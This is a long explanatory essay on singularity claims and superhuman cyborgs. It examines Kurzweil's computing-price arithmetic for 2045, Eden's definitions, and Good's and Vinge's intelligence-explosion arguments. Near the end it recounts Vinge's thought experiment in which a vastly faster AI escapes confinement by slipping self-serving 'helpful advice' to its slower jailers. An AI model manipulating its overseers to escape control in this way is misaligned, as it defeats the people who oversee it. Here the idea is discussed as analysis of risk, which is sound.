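# Superhuman Cyborgs and the Singularity: Forecast or Metaphysical Speculation?

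## What the singularity claim says and where the cyborg comes into it

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which accelerating technology produces minds far beyond ours, after which human affairs cannot continue as we know them. In one version, people themselves become those minds by joining their brains to computers. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of this version, puts the date at 2045. Some critics call this a poor forecast, while others see it as a faith or metaphysics in technical language rather than a forecast. Doctorow, introducing an interview with Kurzweil in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, admitted that he could not tell whether the singularity was a technical belief system or a spiritual one.

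### Where the word "singularity" comes from

Discussions of the singularity usually start with an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on early computers. He died in 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed, he wrote, to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

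Ulam gave no date and no mechanism, did not mention intelligent machines, and did not make clear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". His sentence follows von Neumann's remark that people might one day lose their curiosity about science and turn to entirely different things, so the conversation may have been as much about values as about tools. Both men would also have known "essential singularity" as a mathematical term for a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite.

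Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, popularized the word in its current sense. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first use of the idea in print. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence and observed that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind. Vinge considered the creation of greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity, and so the word's meaning had already changed before most of its present users encountered it. Without such intelligence, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

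Vinge and Kurzweil also linked the word "singularity" to black holes. The computer scientist Amnon Eden, who has edited and organised much of the academic debate, explains the comparison most fully. At the centre of a black hole, in theory, quantities such as density become infinite and so stop meaning anything. In the comparison, an IQ score would likewise mean nothing for a mind far enough beyond ours. The event horizon, a boundary around the centre past which no outside observer can see, stands for our inability to foresee what such minds would do. Kurzweil relies on the event horizon part of the comparison. In his published answers to questions about his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he asks how limited biological brains could imagine the thoughts of a civilisation with trillions of times the intelligence.

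Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, holds that the term "singularity" derives from black holes and not from mathematics. That derivation fits Vinge's and Kurzweil's use of the term better than Ulam's, since Ulam was writing about a mathematician in a mathematical journal some years before "black hole" became a common expression.

### Where the word "cyborg" comes from

The cyborg began as a proposal for space medicine. In the September 1960 issue of the magazine *Astronautics*, Manfred Clynes, who designed physiological instruments, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, wrote that it was more logical to alter the astronaut's body than to carry an earthly environment into space. In the article, *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960), they compared an astronaut in a capsule of air to a fish that takes a little water along to live on land. A clever enough fish, they wrote, with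 a good laboratory and a knowledge of physiology and engineering, would build itself an instrument for breathing air.

Clynes and Kline proposed the name "Cyborg", a contraction of "cybernetic organism", for an organism with added components that extend its power to regulate itself. The components had to work unconsciously, as the body's own controls do. In one of their examples, a sensor measures blood pressure, the device compares the reading with a reference value that suits conditions in space, and the difference determines how much of a drug the device releases. S. Rose had already developed a capsule that sat under the skin and could deliver as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days, and experimenters had implanted such injectors in rats. Clynes and Kline's bolder suggestions included drugs that would cut a crew's sleep to a few hours a day, and a fuel cell run in reverse that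 would recover oxygen from carbon dioxide and make breathing unnecessary.

They wanted machinery to handle the chores of staying alive and leave the astronaut free "to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Raising anyone's intelligence was not the aim. By their definition, a patient whose pacemaker senses the heartbeat and stimulates the heart when it falters is a cyborg, though not superhuman.

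A *superhuman* cyborg is a person whose abilities, through merger with machines, exceed those of any unaided human. Vinge's essay connects this idea to the singularity by listing, among several routes to superhuman intelligence, computer interfaces so intimate that their users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". He called this approach intelligence amplification, or IA, and thought it was probably a much easier route than AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He set a modest standard for the early stages, guessing that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could get top marks in any written intelligence test. That combination requires no surgery. Writers on the subject have never agreed on how closely a machine must join a body before the pair counts as one enhanced being rather than a person with a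 tool.

### Eden's three parts and two scenarios

By 2009 Eden and his colleagues had concluded that they could not weigh the objections to the singularity because it was unclear what the critics were objecting to. Writers disagreed about whether the new minds would be machines or descendants of humans, whether the singularity was an event or a period, and whether it was the only one in history. The group ran conference sessions in 2009 and 2010, then edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a volume of essays, each followed by a short rebuttal.

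Eden drew a definition from this work, arguing that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three elements.

- **Acceleration** is growth at an increasing rate in some quantity. Authors pick very different quantities: intelligence, computations per second for a fixed sum of money, economic output, the rate at which energy flows through a given mass.
- **Discontinuity** is a turning point in human history. In some accounts it takes a few hours, in others decades.
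- **Superintelligence** is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, whatever it is made of.

The definition is useful because an account can include some of its elements without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier rises in complexity. The conversation that Ulam recalled includes acceleration and a turning point but, if Vinge read it rightly, no superintelligence. Eden and his co-editors left superintelligence out of their own 2013 definition because they took it as implied. Recent usage is even looser. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, yet he described it as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Whether that fits Eden's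 definition depends on how gradual a turning point may be.

Eden's claim depends partly on which accounts he counts as careful. He excludes films and popular stories, and could in principle exclude any other account that doesn't fit. The three elements are a useful checklist for comparing authors, but they are weaker evidence that all these authors mean the same thing.

They also leave open who becomes superintelligent, and Eden finds that the term "singularity" covers two quite different scenarios. In the AI scenario, the superior minds are separate machines, software that people build and may then lose control of. Writers on this scenario are often afraid of it, and some count it among the greatest threats to human existence. In the IA scenario, the superior minds are enhanced humans, or their descendants, who have merged their biology with technology. Writers on this scenario are usually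 hopeful and expect an end to disease, ageing and hunger.

Eden blames this ambiguity for much of the confusion in the public debate, and cites articles in the *Guardian* and *Ars Technica* that conflate the two scenarios. The confusion matters because evidence about one scenario may not apply to the other. A proof that no computer program can understand anything would seriously weaken some versions of the AI scenario, but it would not rule out a person whose own neurons do the understanding while implants add memory and speed. If someone proved that living brain tissue cannot exchange signals with a computer fast enough to matter, that would count against the cyborg but have no bearing on a mind in a data centre. Likewise, a program that writes excellent software is evidence about machines, and it takes a further argument to conclude that people will become cleverer.

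Cinema has added to the confusion about the word "cyborg". Eden complains that press articles about AI risk often show Arnold Schwarzenegger's cyborg from *The Terminator*. That character is a machine covered in living tissue, close to the reverse of what Clynes and Kline had in mind, so the most famous "cyborg" belongs to the AI scenario.

The two scenarios are logically compatible and could both come about. Eden describes a race between them, which he sums up with David Pearce's question of whether our successors will be our descendants. Kurzweil tries to remove the contrast. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, a summary of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, maintains that AI is not an alien invasion, because it is evolving from within us. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with them afterwards. His account therefore depends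 on the AI scenario succeeding first, at least up to human level, and then turning into the IA scenario.

### One sentence, three claims

The same summary contains the sentence "By 2045, we will reach the Singularity and expand our intelligence a millionfold." Kurzweil expects us to do this by merging with AI. He predicts that robots the size of blood cells will travel through the capillaries into the brain and connect its top layer to digital neurons in remote computers. The quoted sentence makes at least three claims, any of which could be false while the others were true.

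The first is about capability. Kurzweil claims that brains linked to computers will have about a million times the intelligence that people have now. In his answers about the 2005 book, the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today, while in the 2024 summary "our" intelligence grows a millionfold. The two figures need not conflict, since the earlier one concerns the machines of a single year and the later one the growth of human minds. But both need a unit and neither has one, and finding one will be hard if Eden is right that the ordinary measures of intelligence would fail for such minds.

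The date is a separate claim from the merger, since a person could believe the merger will come but expect it in 2300. Vinge made a similar claim about capability with different years, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil has kept to 2045 since his 2005 book, but what should have happened by then is less fixed. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) defined the singularity as a future period of very fast and far-reaching change, while TIME describes it as the moment when humans merge with AI. Checking whether such a period has begun by a given date requires knowing what marks its beginning.

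The last claim is the easiest to miss because it depends on the words "we" and "our". Kurzweil expects the very intelligent beings of 2045 to be us. Vinge was less sure. In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kevin Kelly, he asked whether someone who had become a million or a billion times bigger would still be the same person, and answered that the new creature would resemble its former self about as much as an adult resembles a fertilised egg. This began to sound to him like death again. Kelly thought it sounded like birth, and Vinge agreed, but added that it would still be the end of Kevin Kelly. He compared a person's essence to indigo dye, which is almost black in a thimble and still fairly blue in a bathtub, but is gone after the next expansion.

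Kurzweil suggests in *The Singularity Is Nearer* that people may one day transfer their memories and personality to a digital medium, according to the Publishers Weekly review. An enhanced brain at least has a continuous history, but a copy could exist while the original was still alive, and the two could disagree about which of them was the person.

### Forecast and metaphysical speculation

A forecast here means a statement about the future definite enough for later events to show it right or wrong, with stated grounds and, ideally, a probability. Ulam's 1958 obituary of von Neumann contains one. Ulam reports that after the Second World War, von Neumann considered an almost immediate calamity extremely likely. This roughly specified the event, its timing and its probability, and by 1958 Ulam could write that it had fortunately proved wrong. The conversation about an "essential singularity",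 reported one page earlier, contains nothing comparable to check.

Metaphysical speculation is a claim about what things fundamentally are, for example what makes someone the same person over time, or whether a mind is a pattern that could continue in any suitable material. Observation alone does not settle such claims. People in this debate often use the label as an insult, but it need not be one, because philosophers give arguments for and against metaphysical claims, and some of those arguments are much better than others. Faith is different because a believer may hold to it without argument or evidence.

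Kurzweil's sentence may contain both kinds of claim. Imagine a woman in 2045 with an artificial extension to her cortex. Given an agreed measure, other people can test her abilities against what Kurzweil promised, and they can check the date. Suppose she passes every test and remembers her childhood. Two observers could accept all of these results and still disagree about whether the original woman survived the procedure or a cleverer successor replaced her. So the claims about capability and date could be forecasts, good or bad, while the claim about the person is metaphysical. The accuracy of the date would neither prove nor refute the claim about the person.

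The main positions in the dispute emphasize different parts of the claim. Kurzweil infers the merger of humans and machines, and its date, from long-run trends in computing. The British mathematician I. J. Good, and Vinge after him, argued from feedback that minds better than ours could design even better ones. Some critics accept that the singularity is a forecast but expect the growth behind it to level off. Others class it with religious hope, myth or metaphysics, and think the dates and curves only make it look like a forecast.

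## Kurzweil's case: a human-machine merger read off from trends

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), an essay that outlines most of his later case, Kurzweil argues that most people misjudge the future because they expect the coming decades to bring change at today's pace. People easily fall into this "intuitive linear" view because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. Kurzweil argues that the pace itself doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

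That figure follows if progress runs at twice the 2000 rate in the first decade of the century, four times in the second, and so on up to 1,024 times in the tenth, for a total of 20,460 years. If the pace instead rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800 years, so the exact number depends on a convention. A bigger difficulty is that "progress" has no unit. Kurzweil bases most of his case on a quantity he can measure, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys.

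### How S-curves add up to an exponential

According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, technological progress as a whole grows exponentially because each stage helps to create the next. He accepts that no single technology grows exponentially for long. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then leveling off as it nears its limits. A rabbit population in a new habitat follows the same curve, leveling off when food and space run short.

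Kurzweil claims that when a method stalls, engineers turn to a different one, which starts its own S-curve from the level the old one reached. Over a long enough period, he argues, these successive S-curves look like one continuous exponential.

Computing is Kurzweil's main example. He plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The trend goes back to the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census and continues through relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only integrated circuits, the fifth of these technologies. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. The trend had already continued through four changes of technology, and he saw no reason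 why it should not continue through a fifth, though some critics expect it to level off even as new technologies replace old ones.

Kurzweil argues that a better method will arrive in time because the tools of one stage are used to build the next. Kurzweil told the online magazine Edge that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and assembled them with screwdrivers and wire. Later engineers set some high-level parameters, and a computer works out twelve levels of intermediate design. In a second feedback loop, firms spend more on computing as it becomes more useful for its price, and the extra spending speeds up improvement.

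Kurzweil thinks these loops do not easily run out of resources. A growing rabbit population runs out of grass, but innovation depends on the tools people have accumulated and on the variety of human ingenuity and markets, which he considers relatively unbounded. He grants that matter and energy limit the amount of computing possible, and expects this limit to matter within a couple of centuries.

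Kurzweil plotted the 49 machines on a logarithmic graph, where growth at a constant rate makes a straight line, and was surprised to find that the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this double exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

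### A loop between knowledge and computation

Kurzweil condensed the argument into a small mathematical model, presented most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. In the model, V is computing power, measured in calculations per second per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time.

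He assumes first that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He then assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Kurzweil assumes that computing power grows in step with knowledge and that both double at regular intervals. He calls the first assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double a computer's speed, together they make it four times as fast.

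Regular doubling does not match his data, however, so he adds the second loop. Let N be the resources that people spend on computing, and suppose that N grows exponentially too, as c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V, and the solution becomes

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

This has an exponential inside the exponent, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

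If knowledge, W, grew at a rate proportional to its own square, or to any power of itself above one, it would become infinite at a definite date, which is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. Kurzweil rejects this possibility because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of apparently finite matter and energy, and he thinks a double exponential fits the data. By "singularity" he therefore means a period of finite but extremely steep growth that unenhanced people could not follow.

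The model explains the shape of the curve if one accepts its assumptions, but it does not supply the constants. Kurzweil gets those by fitting a double exponential to data on twentieth-century machines. He offers no separate measurements of W, so all the evidence concerns V.

### The sum behind 2045

The fitted curve is

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This comes to about one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. The curve's doubling time is a little over fourteen months in 2000 and about eight months in 2045.

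Kurzweil estimates the computing capacity of a brain so that he can compare computers with people. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, his estimate of what it would take to reproduce the functions of all the brain's regions. A detailed simulation of every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹. He rounds humanity up to ten billion people, which at 10¹⁶ each gives 10²⁶ calculations per second for all human brains together.

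| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000, on the 2005 curve | Equivalent in human brains |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | about one |
| 2037 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | about 120,000, or roughly one brain per cent spent |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | about 240 million |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | all ten billion, and some to spare |

Kurzweil reaches the date of 2045 by a further step, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI may arrive, reconstructed with page references in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). He expects the world to be spending at least $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, and $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. A year's spending would then buy a billion times as much, or 10²⁶ calculations per second, so he expects the computers built in a single year to match all living human brains.

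He does not count this as the singularity, because it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, he writes, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A billion times that is 10³⁵, which is one billion times the 10²⁶ of all human brains, so he dates the singularity to the mid-2040s.

The book's figures are slightly inconsistent. In the appendix, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049, and about a fortieth of that in 2045. With $1 trillion of spending, the ratio in 2045 would be roughly 24 million. The four-year gap matters little over such a span, but it shows that the 2045 date is approximate.

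The choice of a billion as the threshold is also a judgement. AI Impacts could not see why the events of the mid-2040s would count as a profound and disruptive transformation but those of the early 2030s would not. Kurzweil has a partial defence, because on his curve a threshold a thousand times lower would bring the date forward by only about seven years.

His forecast is similarly insensitive to errors in his brain estimate. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that tiny tubules inside neurons perform quantum computing, which would make the brain far harder to match. Kurzweil saw little evidence for this but calculated how much it would delay his dates. If each neuron were a thousand times more complex than he assumed, the delay would be about 9 years. A factor of a million would mean a delay of 17 years, and a factor of a billion about 24. Very large errors in the other figures therefore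 hardly matter as long as the curve holds, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the curve.

### Where computation becomes intelligence

Up to this point, Kurzweil's sum compares calculations per second, but he states the result in terms of intelligence. In the 2005 appendix, he expects "nonbiological intelligence" to surpass our own by a factor of billions before 2050, and his published answers about the book also give a billion-fold ratio of intelligence. But a billion times the calculations would mean a billion times the intelligence only if a further premise held, and the curve provides no evidence for that premise.

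In 2001 Kurzweil acknowledged that the hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and discussed the software of intelligence at length. He mainly proposed copying the brain's methods. Scanners were improving exponentially, and he expected that by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells would be able to record the brain's circuits from inside its capillaries.

He also argued that the brain's basic design must be fairly compact. The human genome holds about a billion bytes, most of them redundant. That leaves some 100 million bytes to specify the brain's initial layout, and experience adds the rest. Researchers would therefore not have to copy every connection to learn how a region works.

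Kurzweil offered two early results as evidence. Lloyd Watts had written software that modelled five parallel pathways of the human auditory system and could locate and identify sounds in real time. In San Diego, researchers wired electronic neurons into a network with neurons from spiny lobsters, and the mixed network settled from chaotic firing into stable patterns, much as an all-biological one does. These results made it plausible that engineers could reproduce pieces of neural tissue, but they were far from a thinking brain, and Kurzweil relied on the exponential trend to argue that engineers would get there. AI Impacts found this step weak because Kurzweil argued in his 2005 book that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially but did not compare that growth with progress in hardware, so it remains unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

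Kurzweil believes that once a machine reaches human-level intelligence, it must soon exceed it. Each person has to learn French individually, whereas a computer that has learned it can copy the skill to any number of others in seconds. Electronic circuits were already more than ten million times faster than the electrochemical signals in neurons when he wrote, and computers can store billions of facts without forgetting them. His argument therefore requires only human-level software, because the advantages of the hardware would take the machine past human level.

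### The merger in stages

The first stage is a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges question a computer and some people by text and try to tell which is which. Since 1999, Kurzweil has given 2029 as the date, and he has a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, using a stricter version of the test than usual. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he points out that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass, because instant answers to hard mathematical problems would give it away. He thinks that by the time an AI can pass for a person, it will be well ahead of the best humans in most fields.

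Superhuman AI then helps engineers build the connection to the brain, which Kurzweil expects in the 2030s. His most detailed account of it still dates from 2001. In it, a person swallows billions of nanorobots or has them injected, and they take up positions near the neurons. They communicate with one another and with computers outside the body over a wireless network.

To create virtual reality, the nanorobots block signals from the real senses and replace them with artificial ones. When the person tries to move an arm, the nanorobots intercept the command and move a virtual arm. To alter thinking, they create or suppress connections between neurons and add networks of artificial neurons. Kurzweil considered this a great improvement on surgical implants, which reach only a few places in the brain and are hard to remove, whereas the nanorobots could leave on command.

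Kurzweil thought the remaining obstacles were size and cost. Scientists at the Max Planck Institute had made transistors that could detect, trigger or suppress the firing of a nearby neuron without touching it, and had used them to control the movements of a living leech. By his figures, technology was shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension every decade, or about 175 over thirty years. His forecast of nanorobots is therefore also an extrapolation, from trends in miniaturization and the price of computing.

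In the 2024 book, Kurzweil emphasizes linking the brain to extra layers of digital neurons in remote computers. Biological neurons run at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion. He expects the extra layers to make thought faster and also more abstract than we can now imagine. He predicts that the artificial part of a person's mind will at first have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and millions of times by 2045.

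On Kurzweil's 2005 curve, $1,000 buys computing power equivalent to a million human brains by about 2039. Connecting that power to a brain is harder, and the extra capacity doesn't help a person unless enough of it reaches the neurons.

Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report on the 2024 book, describes a parallel project of simulating particular people. Kurzweil expects that towards the end of this decade, people's messages, photographs and videos will be used to make increasingly realistic simulations of them, with their memories and character. He calls such a copy "You 2". Patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information, is meant to answer whether the copy would be you.

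### What he has repeated and what he has changed

Kurzweil still holds to his forecasts for 2029 and 2045. In a March 2026 article from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (roughly "Genius scientist predicts the exact date of humanity's end"), he expects nanorobots in the early 2030s and a solution to ageing within five to ten years. In September 2026 an article on the Hungarian site itmania.hu, *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, described him as standing by his old forecasts.

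Such reports are weak evidence of new thinking by Kurzweil. The sentence about 2045 that РИА Новости quotes is almost identical to one in his published answers about his 2005 book. The agency also describes the nanorobots as the size of a molecule, which is far smaller than in Kurzweil's own description.

Kurzweil has changed his reasoning more than his dates. In 2005 he said that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every year, and that the doubling was speeding up. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* he says that it doubles about every sixteen months, and that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. These last two figures are consistent, since eighteen years of doubling every sixteen months gives an increase of about 11,600 times.

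He also describes the trend from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic graph, which means ordinary exponential growth rather than the double exponential he described in 2001 and 2005. Between 2023 and 2045, computing per dollar would grow by a factor of more than 200 million on the old curve, but by a factor of about 90,000 if it doubled every sixteen months.

His more recent figures also fit the slower picture. In remarks from 2022 to 2025, collected by the AI website LifeArchitect, he said that computing per constant dollar had grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939. That is about 56 doublings in some 85 years, or one every eighteen months. He adds that better software multiplies the gain from hardware.

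Kurzweil has also lowered his prediction for the growth of human intelligence. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he said that people would multiply their effective intelligence a billion-fold by merging with AI. He now says a million-fold. He had already used both figures for information technology in general, saying in Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity* that it would be a million times more powerful within 20 years and a billion times within 25. Doubling every year gives a million-fold increase in 20 years, but a billion-fold increase in 25 requires the growth to speed up.

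Kurzweil's evidence for the software has also changed. In the Big Think interview, he expected scientists to finish reverse-engineering the human brain by 2029. In the introduction to the 2024 book, he relies far more on what AI systems had already done, such as passing bar exams, writing essays and turning ordinary language into computer code. This strengthens his case for human-level AI by 2029, which no longer has to wait for a complete account of the brain. It supports the merger less, because the machinery still has to work with living neurons.

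Other forecasters have moved towards his date. According to РИА Новости, Kurzweil recalls that participants at a Stanford conference of about a thousand people judged human-level AI to be a hundred years away. By May 2022 the consensus on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2029. It later moved to as early as 2026, and he joked that this put him in the slow camp.

### From the first atoms to human destiny

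Kurzweil's law covers far more than computers. He argues that the acceleration began with life, or earlier, and that technology continues it. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2004), a short statement for Edge, he says that evolution created humans, humans created technology, and humans now use advanced technology to create the next generation of technology. The first cells took billions of years to evolve. The great changes of the Cambrian period, when most animal body plans appeared, took tens of millions of years, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Stone tools and fire took tens of thousands, and by 2001 a comparable shift took a few years. He has no price per calculation for biological evolution and early technology, so he uses the time between major steps instead.

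In the 2024 book he divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each building on how the previous one handled information. The first begins with physics and chemistry, when atoms form a few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang. DNA defines the second epoch, and brains define the third. In the fourth, humans use their brains and thumbs to make technology. The fifth begins when humans merge with machines. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organised to compute as densely as possible.

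In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that a civilisation that invents computers needs only a few centuries to fill its surroundings with intelligence and start expanding at close to the speed of light. If there were millions of technological civilisations, some would have started long before us, and we should have noticed them. Since we have not, he inferred that humans are probably the most advanced civilisation in the universe. He conceded that this seemed very unlikely, but replied that a universe fit for life was just as unlikely and nevertheless exists.

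Kurzweil's language becomes religious in places. He wrote that the purpose of life is to evolve, that evolution moves towards our conception of God without ever reaching it, and that freeing thought from its biological limits may be "an essential spiritual quest". He also described the singularity as part of human destiny.

Kurzweil's critics often leave out his caution that destiny and spiritual quest describe where the process ends and are not his grounds for predicting it. He argued that the force behind it is economic. When one of his companies made its speech-recognition software slightly more intelligent, sales rose, while customers would not take versions two generations old even for free. In his view, competition of this kind among thousands of firms produces the next step, whether or not anyone believes in destiny.

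Someone who rejects what Kurzweil says about God and the cosmos can still accept his price curve and his calculation for 2045. His confidence that the curve will continue is harder to separate from his metaphysics. Computing had changed methods only four times when he wrote, which is a short record for predicting that the next change will come on schedule. He expects it to because he sees computing as a late stage of an evolutionary process that has been accelerating since the first cells.

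## The case from feedback: minds that build better minds

An older argument for the singularity does not depend on Kurzweil's curves. A mind somewhat better than ours should also be somewhat better at designing minds, and the minds it designs can then design better ones. Writers on the subject call this loop an intelligence explosion. It has to start with a machine or person cleverer than whoever made it, but the argument does not require a particular price per calculation or a date.

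### The last invention

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early thinking about the dangers of AI, cites a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers", and traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to a 1959 text by I. J. Good. Most later writers quote the version in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. His argument, with its last step spelled out, runs as follows.

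1. An ultraintelligent machine outdoes people at every intellectual task.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make. Organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* leaves out his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge included the condition when he quoted the passage in 1993.

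Good's conclusion follows easily because his definition of ultraintelligence is so demanding. A program that beats everyone at chess but cannot design a circuit does not meet it. The argument also leaves open how much better each machine is than its predecessor and how long it takes to build. An explosion requires the improvements to stay large and the build times to stay short, and most later disputes are about one of these two conditions.

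Good spent most of his paper on how to build the first machine and wrote little about the feedback loop that would follow. He thought the machine's designers would need to know more about the brain, and he offered a theory of how groups of neurons work together, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. He expected the machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he declined to guess how its successors would work, since machines would design them.

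In an earlier essay, Good (1962) gave a reason to think that machines would not stop at the human level. Evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about the last million of them were in human form. He inferred that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times as much as the lizard machine, but a "baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than the baby. The inference assumes that what took evolution longest will also be hardest for engineers, which may not be true.

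Good also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century. None did, but this does not refute his four steps, which would apply equally to a machine first built in 2100.

### Four routes, and a plea for the human one

Vinge accepted Good's argument for runaway growth in intelligence and thought it could begin from more starting points. His 1993 essay lists four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence: single computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, close interfaces might make their users superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He saw the number of routes as another reason to be confident that one would succeed.

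That reason is weaker than it seems, because Vinge says the first three routes depend largely on better hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay all three. He also took his dates from the hardware trend. His essay therefore uses a feedback argument for what happens after the threshold and a trend argument for when people reach it.

He argues for a sudden change afterwards by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems about as fast as natural selection allows, because each solution has to be tried out in the world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds running such experiments much faster still would be as different from our past as we are from the animals.

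He also described what failure would look like. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate increasingly complex chip design, performance curves would start to level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up. People would have very powerful machines and, in his phrase, "an end of progress".

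Most of what is original in the essay concerns intelligence amplification, the routes that start from people. Vinge did not want less money for AI. He wanted researchers to see that work on networks and interfaces, which looked mundane beside AI, might lead to the same place. Several of his proposals needed only an ordinary computer science department:

- Chess tournaments could admit teams of a human and a computer, which might do for amplification what admitting computers had done for AI.
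- Decision-support software could let the user guide the program as much as the program informs the user.
- Office networks could make a group more effective than its members, for example by separating what an expert knows from the expert's ego.
- People could treat the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He thought this was moving fastest and might reach the singularity before anything else.

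His essay comes closest to the cyborg in its other proposals, which involved living tissue. Artificial limbs already gave engineers a reason to connect nerves to silicon. A link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. Because brains learn, surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons precisely. Plugging into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would take a detailed map of the visual system and an enormous web of electrodes. Adding a fast channel in addition to the brain's existing ones looked harder still. Vinge suggested that the electrodes might have to be present while the brain was forming, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

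Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove safer than AI, but by the end of the essay he was unsure. One informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might turn out more benign, because humans have millions of years of deadly competition behind them. He concluded only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. Twelve years later, his lecture outline *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) still listed amplification alongside AI among the possible paths.

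Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" to mean a mind that thinks like ours but faster, not an amplified human. He introduced the term to argue that nobody could keep a superior machine locked up. If you were imprisoned in your house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, each of their days would give you about 2,700 years to devise "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Strong superhumanity would take more than speed. A dog's mind run at enormous speed for a thousand years of dog time would probably not arrive at a single human insight, though it might if someone had cleverly rewired it first.

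By this distinction, an implant that only sped up a person's neurons would produce weak superhumanity. Strong superhumanity would need new kinds of connection. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech and to copy and merge parts of themselves.

### The argument premise by premise

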